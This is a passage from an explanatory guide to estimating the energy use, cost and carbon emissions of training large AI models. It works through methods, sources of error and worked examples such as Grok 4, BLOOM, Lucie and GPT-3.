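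Changes to the training set-up also affect energy use. On the Brookhaven server, the image classifier drew 4.6 kW with batches of 512 images and 5.76 kW with batches of 4,096, a quarter more. Longer sequences need more compute per token, so if a developer lengthens them late in training, each remaining token will use more energy than the early readings suggest. The Olmo 3 team doubled its number of chips early in the run, so extrapolating from the first week's energy by calendar days would have underestimated the energy for the rest of the run by roughly half.

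It is therefore better to scale by tokens than by days. Metered energy per token processed does not depend on the number of chips, as long as they stay about equally busy. Olmo 3's pre-training used about 259 kWh of data-centre energy per billion tokens. At that rate, a developer with 2 trillion tokens left would need about another 520 MWh, plus an allowance for crashes.

GPU power measured in one stage of training is a poor guide to power in another. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs write answers and others update the model. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues estimate that the GPUs writing answers drew around 600 watts each, while those updating the model drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75 per cent of the time waiting for answers. Multiplying all the GPU-hours in this stage by the pre-training power would therefore overstate its energy use.

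Some teams extrapolate across machines as well as over time. For an earlier series of models from the same institute, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the GPU power of a single server several times a second and multiplied by the number of servers, which assumes that the chosen server behaves like the others. The draw swung between about 15 and 85 per cent of the hardware's maximum, so a few spot readings could land on the peaks or the dips. The meter therefore has to record often and for long enough to give a fair average.

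A developer's own energy figure may cover only part of the work. The report on the Swiss open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) multiplies about 2 million logged GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts, below the 660-watt limit set on each module, to get 1.1 GWh. According to the report, this omits post-training, evaluation, experiments, idle time and some stages missing from the logs. The project's full allocation was 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh by the same method. Neither figure includes data-centre overhead such as cooling.

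### Renting the chips or owning them

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply the chip-hours by a rental price, as if the developer had rented everything. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used a price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. At $2 per hour, 246 million H100-hours cost $492 million, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $490 million.

Large developers often own their chips, however, and chips are still worth something when the run ends. The ownership method counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve in computing power per dollar, which means about 28 per cent a year. Their formula is

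value lost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value at the start of the run, before compounding. The value per chip includes its share of the server and the network. An A100 that cost $15,000 in 2020 came to about $30,600 with the rest of the server (a factor of 1.66) and the links between servers (1.23). A year later it would be worth about $22,200, and each hour of training would reduce that by about 82 cents. A million chip-hours would cost about $820,000 before electricity.

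Epoch AI used a similar method for Grok 4 and again got $490 million. It assumed that electricity cost 8 to 20 cents per kWh, so the 310 GWh would account for $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the total. Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement supports the cost per hour but would not reveal a mistake in the number of hours.

The methods usually agree less closely than this. Across the large models that Cottier and colleagues studied, estimates based on public cloud prices were on average about twice those based on ownership. The researchers consider the cloud-based figures overestimates, because developers of the largest models mostly own their hardware or negotiate private deals, and they recommend the ownership method where the data allow it.

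The few known costs don't settle whether the cloud or the ownership method is more accurate. Cottier and colleagues infer that the final run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, cost about $1.2 million. Their cloud estimate was $2 million and their ownership estimate was under $1 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost inferred from the training log is $1.98 million, against a cloud estimate of $1.5 million and an ownership estimate of $0.7 million. The ownership estimate was too low both times. Their 90 per cent interval for the ownership method runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs.

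The rental method also depends on the date. In 2026, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices. By mid-October, an index of transactions put the price at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting Grok 4's chip-hours would cost about $670 million at the transaction price and $870 million at the advertised price. A cost estimate should therefore state the price it uses, the date of that price, and whether it is a transaction price or an advertised one.

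### From FLOP straight to dollars

When an outsider knows only the compute, the chip-hour formula and the rental price combine into one line, which Denain and Wu give as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One set of estimates assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and pre-training utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800 chips, whose peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, would take 11.2 million chip-hours at 25 per cent utilisation and cost $22.5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

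The cost is $12 million under the most favourable combination, 35 per cent utilisation and a price of $1.50, and $56 million under the least favourable, 15 per cent and $3.00. It is unlikely that both inputs would be at their extremes, though. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so if utilisation and price vary independently, the cost has about an 80 per cent chance of falling between $15 million and $45 million. Uncertainty about the compute itself would widen this range.

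### Chip time costs more than electricity

Cottier and colleagues also divided the ownership cost of final training runs into its parts. On average across the models in their study, the shares were:

| Part | Share of hardware and energy cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
| Rest of the servers | 29% |
| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

Energy is a still smaller part of the cost of developing a model, which includes experiments and the people who run them. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues estimated that energy made up 2 to 6 per cent, hardware 47 to 64 per cent, and pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, 29 to 49 per cent. Without the shares, energy is still at most 7 per cent. The estimates cover only four models, from 2020 to 2023, and the staff costs rest on rough guesses about how much each listed contributor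 worked, but those guesses would have to be very wrong for electricity to be a major expense. Although energy is a small part of the budget, the team warns that permits and grid connections may hold up larger clusters.

A developer who trains on fewer tokens saves money mostly on chip time. Halving the pre-training of the larger Olmo 3 model would save about $1.05 million in chip rental. It would also save 710 MWh of electricity, worth only $57,000 to $142,000 at 8 to 20 cents per kWh. Hourly rental prices normally include electricity, so a developer who rents would save about $1.05 million in total.

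A developer who owns its chips saves only the cost of electricity if they sit idle after a shorter run. The chips still lose value as better ones come out, whether or not they are running. To recover the value lost in that time, the developer has to give the chips other work, which will use about as much electricity as the shorter run saved.

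## Convert energy into carbon emissions

The last conversion multiplies the energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity:

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

With energy in megawatt-hours and carbon intensity in kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the result is in tonnes. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 GPUs in a Microsoft data centre, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated

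1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg/kWh = 552 tCO2e

Thoppilan and colleagues did the same for Google's LaMDA:

451 MWh × 0.056 kg/kWh = 25 tCO2e

LaMDA took 13 per cent more compute than GPT-3 and had less than a twentieth of the emissions.

| | GPT-3 | LaMDA | GPT-3 ÷ LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.55 × 10²³ | 0.9 |
| Energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 451 | 2.9 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.429 | 0.056 | 7.7 |
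| Emissions (tCO2e) | 552 | 25 | 22 |

Google's chips did more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour, which accounts for a factor of about three in the gap. The rest comes from the carbon intensity of the electricity. With electricity as carbon-intensive as GPT-3's, LaMDA would have emitted 193 tonnes.

The figure of 0.429 kg per kWh is the average for the United States, which Patterson and colleagues applied to Microsoft's data centre, not a measurement of the electricity that GPT-3 used. The averages for individual American grids are often far from the national one. One published source gives estimates of 0.24 kg for San Francisco and 0.74 kg for Des Moines, Iowa. At those rates, GPT-3 would have emitted 310 and 948 tonnes respectively.

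### Finding the carbon intensity

Those two regional values come from Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019). *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* matches the locations of Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres to public data on local grids, and assumes that each data centre uses its local grid's average electricity. The values range from 16 grams per kilowatt-hour in Zürich to 920 in Mumbai. Lacoste and colleagues also built an online calculator that estimates emissions from the type of GPU, the training time and the region.

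Dodge and colleagues found a narrower range when they compared 16 cloud regions, with averages from 200 grams per kilowatt-hour in the cleanest to 755 in the dirtiest. They also calculated what one small training job would have emitted if started at different times of year. Within a region, the result changed little from month to month, so an estimate that uses the right region but ignores the time of year should still be close.

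Getting the location wrong causes a much larger error. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used public information to estimate BLOOM's emissions at 220 tCO2e, against published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. BLOOM was trained in France on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, and France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

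Published values disagree even when the location is correct. Lacoste and colleagues give 0.566 kg per kWh for Google's data centre in Council Bluffs and 0.737 kg for Microsoft's in Des Moines, although both cities are in Iowa. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, give 0.478 kg for Council Bluffs in late 2020.

Carbon intensity values also go out of date as grids change. For France, Lacoste and colleagues listed 105 grams per kWh in 2019, BLOOM's developers used 57 in 2022, and a 2026 study of another model trained on Jean Zay used 21.7, the French grid operator's figure for 2024. Part of the fall may come from different ways of counting, such as whether the figure includes building the power stations. BLOOM's 433 MWh come to 24.7 tonnes at 57 grams per kWh and 9.4 tonnes at 21.7. An estimate therefore needs to use a carbon intensity from the year of the run and state its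 source.

To compare models rather than data centres, an estimator can use the same carbon intensity for every model. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, does this with a US average of 0.385 kg per kWh. The choice can reverse the order of two models. On their own grids, BLOOM comes to 27 tonnes and Meta's OPT to 82, because BLOOM was trained on a lower-carbon grid. Those totals imply that BLOOM used about 474 MWh and OPT about 355 MWh, so at 0.385 kg per kWh BLOOM comes to about 182 tonnes and OPT to about 137.

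### The local grid or the electricity a company has bought

Companies calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the data centre's local grid. The market-based method uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has bought under contract, which may be generated elsewhere.

Much of this buying takes the form of renewable energy certificates. According to Lacoste and colleagues, each one certifies that a producer has added one megawatt-hour of renewable energy to the grid, and the buyer can set it against a megawatt-hour of other electricity. A company that buys enough certificates to cover its yearly consumption can report market-based emissions of zero, even though its data centres draw the same grid electricity as their neighbours.

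Google uses a stricter version in Patterson and colleagues' paper, which gives both a gross and a net figure. The gross figure is location-based. The net figure deducts clean energy that Google has bought, but only if it was generated on the same local grid in the same hour.

The hourly rule makes a large difference for solar power. Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh every hour on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, and its owner buys 240 MWh of solar power a day, all of it generated during eight hours of daylight.

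- The location-based total is 240 MWh × 0.4, or 96 tonnes a day.
- Matched over the whole day, the purchases cover everything, and the total is zero.
- Matched hour by hour, the purchases cover only the 80 MWh used in daylight. The other 160 MWh emit 64 tonnes.

The same spread appears in a real run, the training of Google's mixture-of-experts model Switch Transformer, which used 179 MWh in Georgia. Its emissions were 72.2 tonnes at the gross intensity of 0.403 kg per kWh and 59.1 tonnes at the net intensity of 0.330 kg per kWh. The paper also states that Google has bought enough renewable energy since 2017 to match all its data centres' consumption, and concludes that the impact of its remaining training emissions is zero. A reader could therefore find 72, 59 or 0 tonnes for the same run.

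The gap between gross and net carbon intensity depends on how much clean power a company has bought in each place. In Iowa, where Google buys wind power and the wind is strong at night, the intensity was 0.478 kg of CO2e per kWh gross and 0.080 kg net. For T5, a language model that Google trained in Taiwan in 2019, both were 0.545 kg.

Whether a figure is gross or net affects the comparison between GPT-3 and LaMDA. LaMDA's 0.056 kg per kWh is lower than the net figure for Iowa, and Thoppilan and colleagues call it "our energy mix" without stating whether it is gross or net. If it is net, it includes Google's clean energy purchases, while the GPT-3 figure is a national average, so some of the 22-fold difference comes from the accounting.

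Researchers also disagree about how much training in a region with a clean grid reduces emissions. Lacoste and colleagues warn that if most developers moved there, the servers would fill up and other work would have to run elsewhere, so total emissions would fall by much less than the difference between the grids suggests. When reviewers of early drafts raised a similar objection, Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres are idle much of the time, that cloud companies can build more of them, and that buying renewable energy pays for new wind and solar plants.

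That reply is strongest for a company like Google, which invests in new plants and can choose where to put its chips. It is weaker for a developer renting GPUs in a tight market like that of 2026, where little capacity is idle and renting in a clean data centre may push another customer into a dirtier one. Neither paper measured how much work moves this way.

### Why two estimates for Grok 4 differ by half

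Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 154,000 tCO2e, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 72,816 tCO2e. Neither estimate includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training emissions by multiplying its energy estimate, 315 GWh before rounding, by 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, a general value for electricity from natural gas. It used this value because xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis appears to have run mainly on mobile gas generators during the training. The local grid's average intensity would have been the wrong choice for a data centre that produced its own power.

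Stanford HAI describes its method in the report's appendix but does not list the inputs for each model. It used Lacoste and colleagues' calculator, with GPU-hours from Epoch AI's database or from developers' papers. It chose the region based on where the developer's team was located. For newer chips such as the H100, it substituted the A100, the previous generation.

The published total is enough to work out the likely inputs. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, and

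246 million hours × 0.4 kW × 0.74 kg/kWh = 72,816 tonnes

The result matches to the last digit, so Stanford HAI very probably used these numbers, although it has not confirmed this. The carbon intensity of 0.74 kg is the rounded value for Microsoft's data centre in Des Moines. The appendix does not explain why it would apply to a model that xAI trained in Tennessee.

| Input | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (reconstructed) | Epoch AI ÷ Stanford HAI |
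|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | 246 million | 1 |
| Average power per GPU | 0.525 kW | 0.4 kW | 1.31 |
| Rest of the computing equipment | × 2.03 | left out | 2.03 |
| Cooling and power losses | × 1.2 | left out | 1.2 |
| Energy | 315 GWh | 98 GWh | 3.2 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg/kWh | 0.74 kg/kWh | 0.66 |
| Emissions | 154,000 t | 72,816 t | 2.1 |

The two energy estimates differ by a factor of 3.2. The factor between the carbon totals is about a third smaller because Stanford HAI's carbon intensity is higher. At Epoch AI's 0.49 kg per kWh, Stanford HAI's energy figure would give only 48,000 tonnes.

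Epoch AI's energy figure is much more plausible. The reconstructed inputs give 0.4 kWh per H100-hour, which is less than the GPU alone uses in training. They also combine an A100's power with an H100's hours, which is inconsistent because the slower A100 would have needed more hours to do the same work. Epoch AI's energy per H100-hour is within 10% of what Newkirk and colleagues' measurements imply.

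Both estimates depend on the same uncertain number of GPU-hours, and the carbon intensity is uncertain too. Small mobile generators usually burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than large gas power stations, so the true carbon intensity for Colossus may have been above 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour.

Stanford HAI reports that it verified the calculator against published emissions, and its figure for GPT-3, 588 tonnes, is within 7 per cent of Patterson and colleagues' 552. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an older chip that the calculator covers, so such a check would not reveal a problem with estimates for the H100. Patterson and colleagues tested the calculator themselves in 2021, on models whose energy use they mostly knew from measurements. Its results averaged 0.92 times their gross figures but ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times, even with the hardware and approximate location known.

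### Idle machines and manufacturing

Multiplying energy by carbon intensity covers only the electricity that the estimator has counted. The simplest estimates count only dynamic power, the electricity that the chips draw while they compute, which gives the 24.7 tonnes above for BLOOM. A 2023 study by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimated 50.5 tonnes for the same run. The additional 25.8 tonnes come from manufacturing the equipment and from the electricity that the machines and the network use even when no job is running.

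Emissions from making the chips, servers and buildings are called embodied emissions. They occur before training starts, so an estimator has to assign each run a share of them, usually in proportion to the hardware's working life:

embodied share = manufacturing emissions × (chip-hours of the run ÷ chip-hours over the hardware's lifetime)

Neither BLOOM total includes the experiments around the final run. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model itself, estimates that the final run produced roughly 37 per cent of the project's emissions.

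*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) is a more recent and more detailed example. Lucie is a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters from a French consortium. It trained for about three months on the newest part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which has 1,456 H100 GPUs, and used 574,564 GPU-hours. The team first calculated the yearly emissions of that whole part, spreading manufacturing emissions over the years each type of equipment stays in use.

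| Source | Manufacturing total (tCO2e) | Years in use | tCO2e per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Power supply | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 |
| Electricity (10,299 MWh at 21.7 g/kWh) | – | – | 223.5 |
| Total | 2,169 | | about 418 |

They then divided the yearly total by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that researchers actually use in a year, which gave 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie's share is

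574,564 GPU-hours × 36.7 g = 21.1 tCO2e

This way of dividing also accounts for idle power, because the yearly electricity includes what the machines draw between jobs, and the team divided it over only the hours in use. Electricity accounts for about 11.3 of Lucie's 21.1 tonnes, and the simple formula would have given only that part.

Léobet and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of the total to manufacturing and 54 per cent to operation. Their 46 per cent includes emissions from refrigerant leaks and diesel for emergency generators, which come from running the centre. Without them, manufacturing accounts for about 42 per cent.

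The share is this high because French electricity is so clean. At Olmo 3's data centre in Texas, where electricity emits 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour, the roughly 520 MWh for the same run would have emitted about 172 tonnes. The other 9.8 tonnes would have been around 5 per cent of the total. An estimator can reasonably leave out embodied emissions for a run on a fossil-heavy grid, where the uncertainty about chip-hours is far larger, but doing so on a grid as clean as France's would omit nearly half the footprint.

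The ten-year lifetime assumed for servers and GPUs consists of six years of intensive computing and four of lighter use. If the team had spread the hardware's manufacturing emissions over only the six intensive years, Lucie's total would have been about 23.6 tonnes, 12 per cent more. A commercial developer that replaces its chips sooner would have to assign more manufacturing emissions to each run.

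Nvidia's figure of 164 kg for making one H100 covers only part of the manufacturing process, as Léobet and colleagues acknowledge. But the four GPUs in each server together account for 656 kg, compared with 1,400 kg for the rest of the server. If the true figure per GPU were twice as high, the yearly total would rise by only about 6 per cent.

The team suggests an overall uncertainty of about 20 per cent but did not calculate one. The assessment includes preparing the text, which added about 15 kg, but leaves out the building (over 50 years old), the staff, and any failed runs and experiments before the final training. These omissions make the total lower than a complete count would. The assessment gives no credit for waste heat, although Jean Zay passes about 37 per cent of the energy it uses to a district heating network. Crediting this heat would have brought the total below 21 tonnes.

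### Rescaling from a published figure

When a similar model already has a published footprint, an estimator can skip the energy calculation and adjust that figure:

new emissions ≈ published emissions × (new tokens ÷ old tokens) × (new carbon intensity ÷ old carbon intensity)

The developers of T0, which is Google's T5 trained further, used this shortcut. They adjusted T5's published figure of 46.7 tCO2e for the number of tokens and the electricity grid, and arrived at 8.9 tCO2e for T0.

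Scaling by tokens works only if both models use the same number of parameters per token. This holds for T0 and the largest T5, which both have 11 billion parameters. For models of different sizes, the estimator has to scale by the ratio of compute instead.

The table tests the shortcut on data from Patterson and colleagues and from the LaMDA paper. Each estimate is T5's 46.7 tonnes scaled by compute and by gross carbon intensity (for LaMDA, by its stated 0.056 kg per kWh), shown next to the published figure.

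| Model | Chip | Rescaled from T5 (tCO2e) | Published (tCO2e) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | TPU-v3 | 98 | 96.4 | +2% |
| Switch Transformer | TPU-v3 | 70 | 72.2 | −3% |
| GShard | TPU-v3 | 5.7 | 4.8 | +18% |
| LaMDA | TPU-v3 | 42 | 25.2 | +67% |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 285 | 552 | −48% |

Rescaling from T5 is almost exact for Meena and Switch Transformer, two other Google models from 2019 and 2020, because Google trained them on the same type of chip as T5, at a similar speed and in data centres with nearly the same PUE. GPT-3 ran on a different chip that used about twice as much energy per FLOP, so rescaling from T5 gives only half its emissions.

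The failed estimate for LaMDA is more instructive because LaMDA used the same chip as T5. Google ran the chip at 56.5 per cent of peak speed for LaMDA, against 37 per cent for T5, so each FLOP took less electricity. An estimator who knew only the type of chip could not have foreseen this difference.

A rescaled figure inherits the errors and omissions of the original. Patterson and colleagues used a measured 310 watts for each of T5's chips, including its share of the server. If they had used the rated 450 watts, T5's total would have been 68 tonnes instead of 47, and any figure rescaled from it would also have been 45 per cent too high. T5's 46.7 tonnes leave out the manufacture of the chips, so a figure derived from them does too, and changing the carbon intensity does not add those emissions. If the published figure is market-based, the estimator has to divide by the market-based intensity,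 because dividing by the grid average would treat the company's electricity purchases as a property of the model.

The shortcut is most reliable when a developer starts from the metered total of one of its own runs and changes only the number of tokens.

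## Check the estimate against published figures and the growth trend

Comparing a finished estimate with published figures for similar runs, and with the rate at which runs have grown, catches mistakes of a factor of ten, such as counting every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model. It can't confirm an estimate to within 50 per cent, because most published figures are no more certain than that.

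### Six published footprints

The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI gives training emissions for thirteen models but doesn't mark which figures are based on developers' disclosures. The table shows six of the large models, and its last column is a recalculation that includes the whole data centre.

| Model | Published (tCO2e) | What the figure rests on | Recounted (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
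| GPT-3 (2020) | 588 | Disclosure: OpenAI and Microsoft shared details of the run with researchers | 552 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5,184 | Inference: leaked chip count and duration | about 17,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 597 | Both: disclosed GPU-hours, assumed power and carbon intensity | about 1,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,930 | Disclosure: Meta's own estimate | about 15,000 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 59,200 | Inference: GPU-hours pieced together by outsiders | about 125,000 |
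| Grok 4 (2025) | 72,816 | Inference: GPU-hours pieced together by outsiders | about 154,000 |

For GPT-3, the recount is Patterson and colleagues' 2021 figure, which the published one nearly matches.

The match for Llama 3.1 confirms nothing, because the published figure is Meta's own. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours at 700 watts per GPU, the rated power of an H100 without the rest of its server, which gives 21.6 GWh. Measurements by Newkirk and colleagues imply 1.17 kWh per H100-hour, and at that rate the run used about 36 GWh. Meta's implied carbon intensity of 0.41 kg per kWh then gives about 15,000 tonnes, so disclosed energy and carbon figures can be 40 per cent too low.

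The GPT-4 figure depends on a leak. SemiAnalysis examined leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to an article in an AI policy newsletter, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The lower number of days reproduces the published figure exactly:

25,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × 0.4 kW × 0.24 kg/kWh = 5,184 tonnes

Stanford HAI very probably used these inputs, though it hasn't confirmed them. The 0.24 kg figure is for San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices, but the location of a developer's offices is a poor guide to the grid that supplies its chips. The recount uses the US average of 0.429 kg and 1.8 times the chips' rated power, the ratio in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

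The same shortcut accounts for most of the other gaps. Multiplying 200 million GPU-hours by an A100's 0.4 kW and the 0.74 kg per kilowatt-hour used in the Grok 4 figure gives exactly the Grok 3 figure. The DeepSeek V3 figure matches the developer's 2.66 million pre-training GPU-hours multiplied by 0.4 kW and 0.56 kg per kilowatt-hour. An estimate that includes the servers and the building should be two to three times as high as these published figures for a similar run.

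### Energy per unit of compute

Emissions vary with the grid, so energy divided by compute is a better basis for comparison. The energy figures for these four runs include the whole data centre.

| Run | Chip | Energy (MWh) | Compute (FLOP) | MWh per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | 1,287 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 4,100 |
| LaMDA | TPU-v3 | 451 | 3.55 × 10²³ | 1,270 |
| Olmo 3 32B | H100 | 1,423 | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 1,340 |
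| Grok 4 | H100 | 310,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 620 |

If an estimate for a run on H100s falls far outside 600 to 1,400 MWh per 10²⁴ FLOP, it probably contains a mistake.

Grok 4 is at the low end. Epoch AI estimates both its training compute and the 246 million H100-hours it used. Together these figures imply that each chip averaged 565 teraFLOP/s, or 57 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which few large runs have reached. At a more usual 35 to 50 per cent, the same hours would yield 3.1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either the compute estimate is somewhat too high, the hours estimate is too low, or xAI did part of the work in a faster number format.

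Checking ratios won't catch a misunderstanding of what the developer computed. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated that Google's automated search for a better language-model design, which produced the Evolved Transformer, had emitted 284 tonnes. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), who had access to Google's records, put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*.

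Assuming older GPUs and an average data centre on an average grid accounted for about a factor of 5. The other factor of 18.7 came from assuming that the search had trained full-size models, when it had used a small stand-in task. Some later papers then mistook the emissions of the one-off search for those of training the model it found. That training took 120 TPU-hours and emitted 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the figure those papers repeated.

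### How fast the totals grow

The growth trend offers a further check on an estimate for a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Here "frontier" means the five largest models by compute at the time. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor.

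| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a frontier language model | 5× | since 2020 | 4–6× (90%) |
| Compute of notable AI models of all kinds | 4.3× | since 2010 | not stated |
| Power drawn by a frontier run | 2.2× | up to 2025 | not stated |
| Length of a frontier run | 1.4× | since 2020 | 1.3–1.5× (90%) |
| Cost of the final run, 2024 study | 2.4× | since 2016 | 2.0–3.1× (95%) |
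| Cost of training, 2026 dashboard | 3.5× | not stated | not stated |

The two growth rates for cost differ considerably. The 2.4 comes from Cottier and colleagues and covers energy and the hardware's lost value for the final run, but not development compute. The 3.5 is Epoch AI's current figure. It fits the other figures on the same dashboard, where training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4. Anyone who quotes a growth rate for cost should therefore name the study and its period.

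As of early December 2026, the largest known training run was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure comes from Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may exist.

The hardware method gives a quick test of this estimate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These were Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which reach about 2,500 teraFLOP/s each with 16-bit numbers. At 35 to 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would take 87 to 124 days to perform the estimated computation, which is a normal length for a frontier run.

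The same article describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, but the 100,000 must refer to GPUs. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. At 1.2 kW each, those GPUs would draw 8.6 GW, nearly three quarters of the rated power of all the AI chips in the world's data centres at the end of 2025.

The growth trend is a much looser check than the hardware. The record for training compute rose from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ in 14 months, a factor of 1.9. Growth of 5 times a year would have raised it by a factor of 6.5. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, compute grew about 3,000-fold in a little over six years, or 3.5 times a year. The fitted trend is steeper partly because GPT-3 was far larger than most models of its time.

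Individual developers also depart from the trend. Transformer reports that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training was a cheaper way to improve the model and because OpenAI lacked the chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have tied up about half of its GPUs for three months. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably still higher, because spending on experiments had grown.

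An estimate several times above or below the trend is therefore not necessarily wrong. Existing hardware sets a firmer upper limit. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at full scale for 100 days at 50 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, it would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so an estimate well above that for a 100-day run at a single site is very unlikely to be right.

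### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Compute grows about 5 times a year, but the power of a frontier run only about doubles. Better chips do more arithmetic with each kilowatt-hour, and longer runs spread the energy over more days. For yearly growth factors, this means

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

Epoch AI, in work with the electricity research institute EPRI, puts compute growth at 4 to 5 times a year. The energy efficiency of leading GPUs improves by 40 per cent a year, and run length has grown by 26 to 50 per cent. Values near the middle give

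4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) = 2.3

The observed growth in power is 2.2 times a year. The close match is partly luck, because the inputs are uncertain. If compute grew 4 times a year and run length grew by 50 per cent, the estimate would be 1.9. If compute grew 5 times a year, run length grew by 26 per cent and efficiency improved by the 26 per cent that Epoch AI finds for a broader set of GPUs, it would be 3.1.

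Energy and emissions grow faster than power, because spreading a run over more time lowers its power but not its energy. Only chip efficiency offsets the growth in compute, so energy grows by about 4.5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.2 times a year. Energy use grew 2.9 times a year between GPT-3 (1,287 MWh) and Grok 4 (310,000 MWh). Scaling last year's emissions by the growth in power gives a result about 30 per cent too low, even if carbon intensity stays the same.

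### How long a run can usefully be

Run length can't keep growing by 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these gains make the same spending about 4.05 times as productive after a year's wait.

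Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date, spends the same amount each month and keeps the chips and algorithms it starts with. Starting earlier gives more months of training but locks in older technology. A run of L years is then worth

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median. The 90 per cent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

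| Run length | Useful training by the finish date, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

The formula implies a soft limit on run length. A developer loses only 6 per cent by training for a full year, so a 12-month run is possible. But the formula makes an 18-month run unlikely, and an estimate that needs one is suspect. The argument assumes smooth progress, although Epoch AI doubts that sudden jumps would change the conclusion much.

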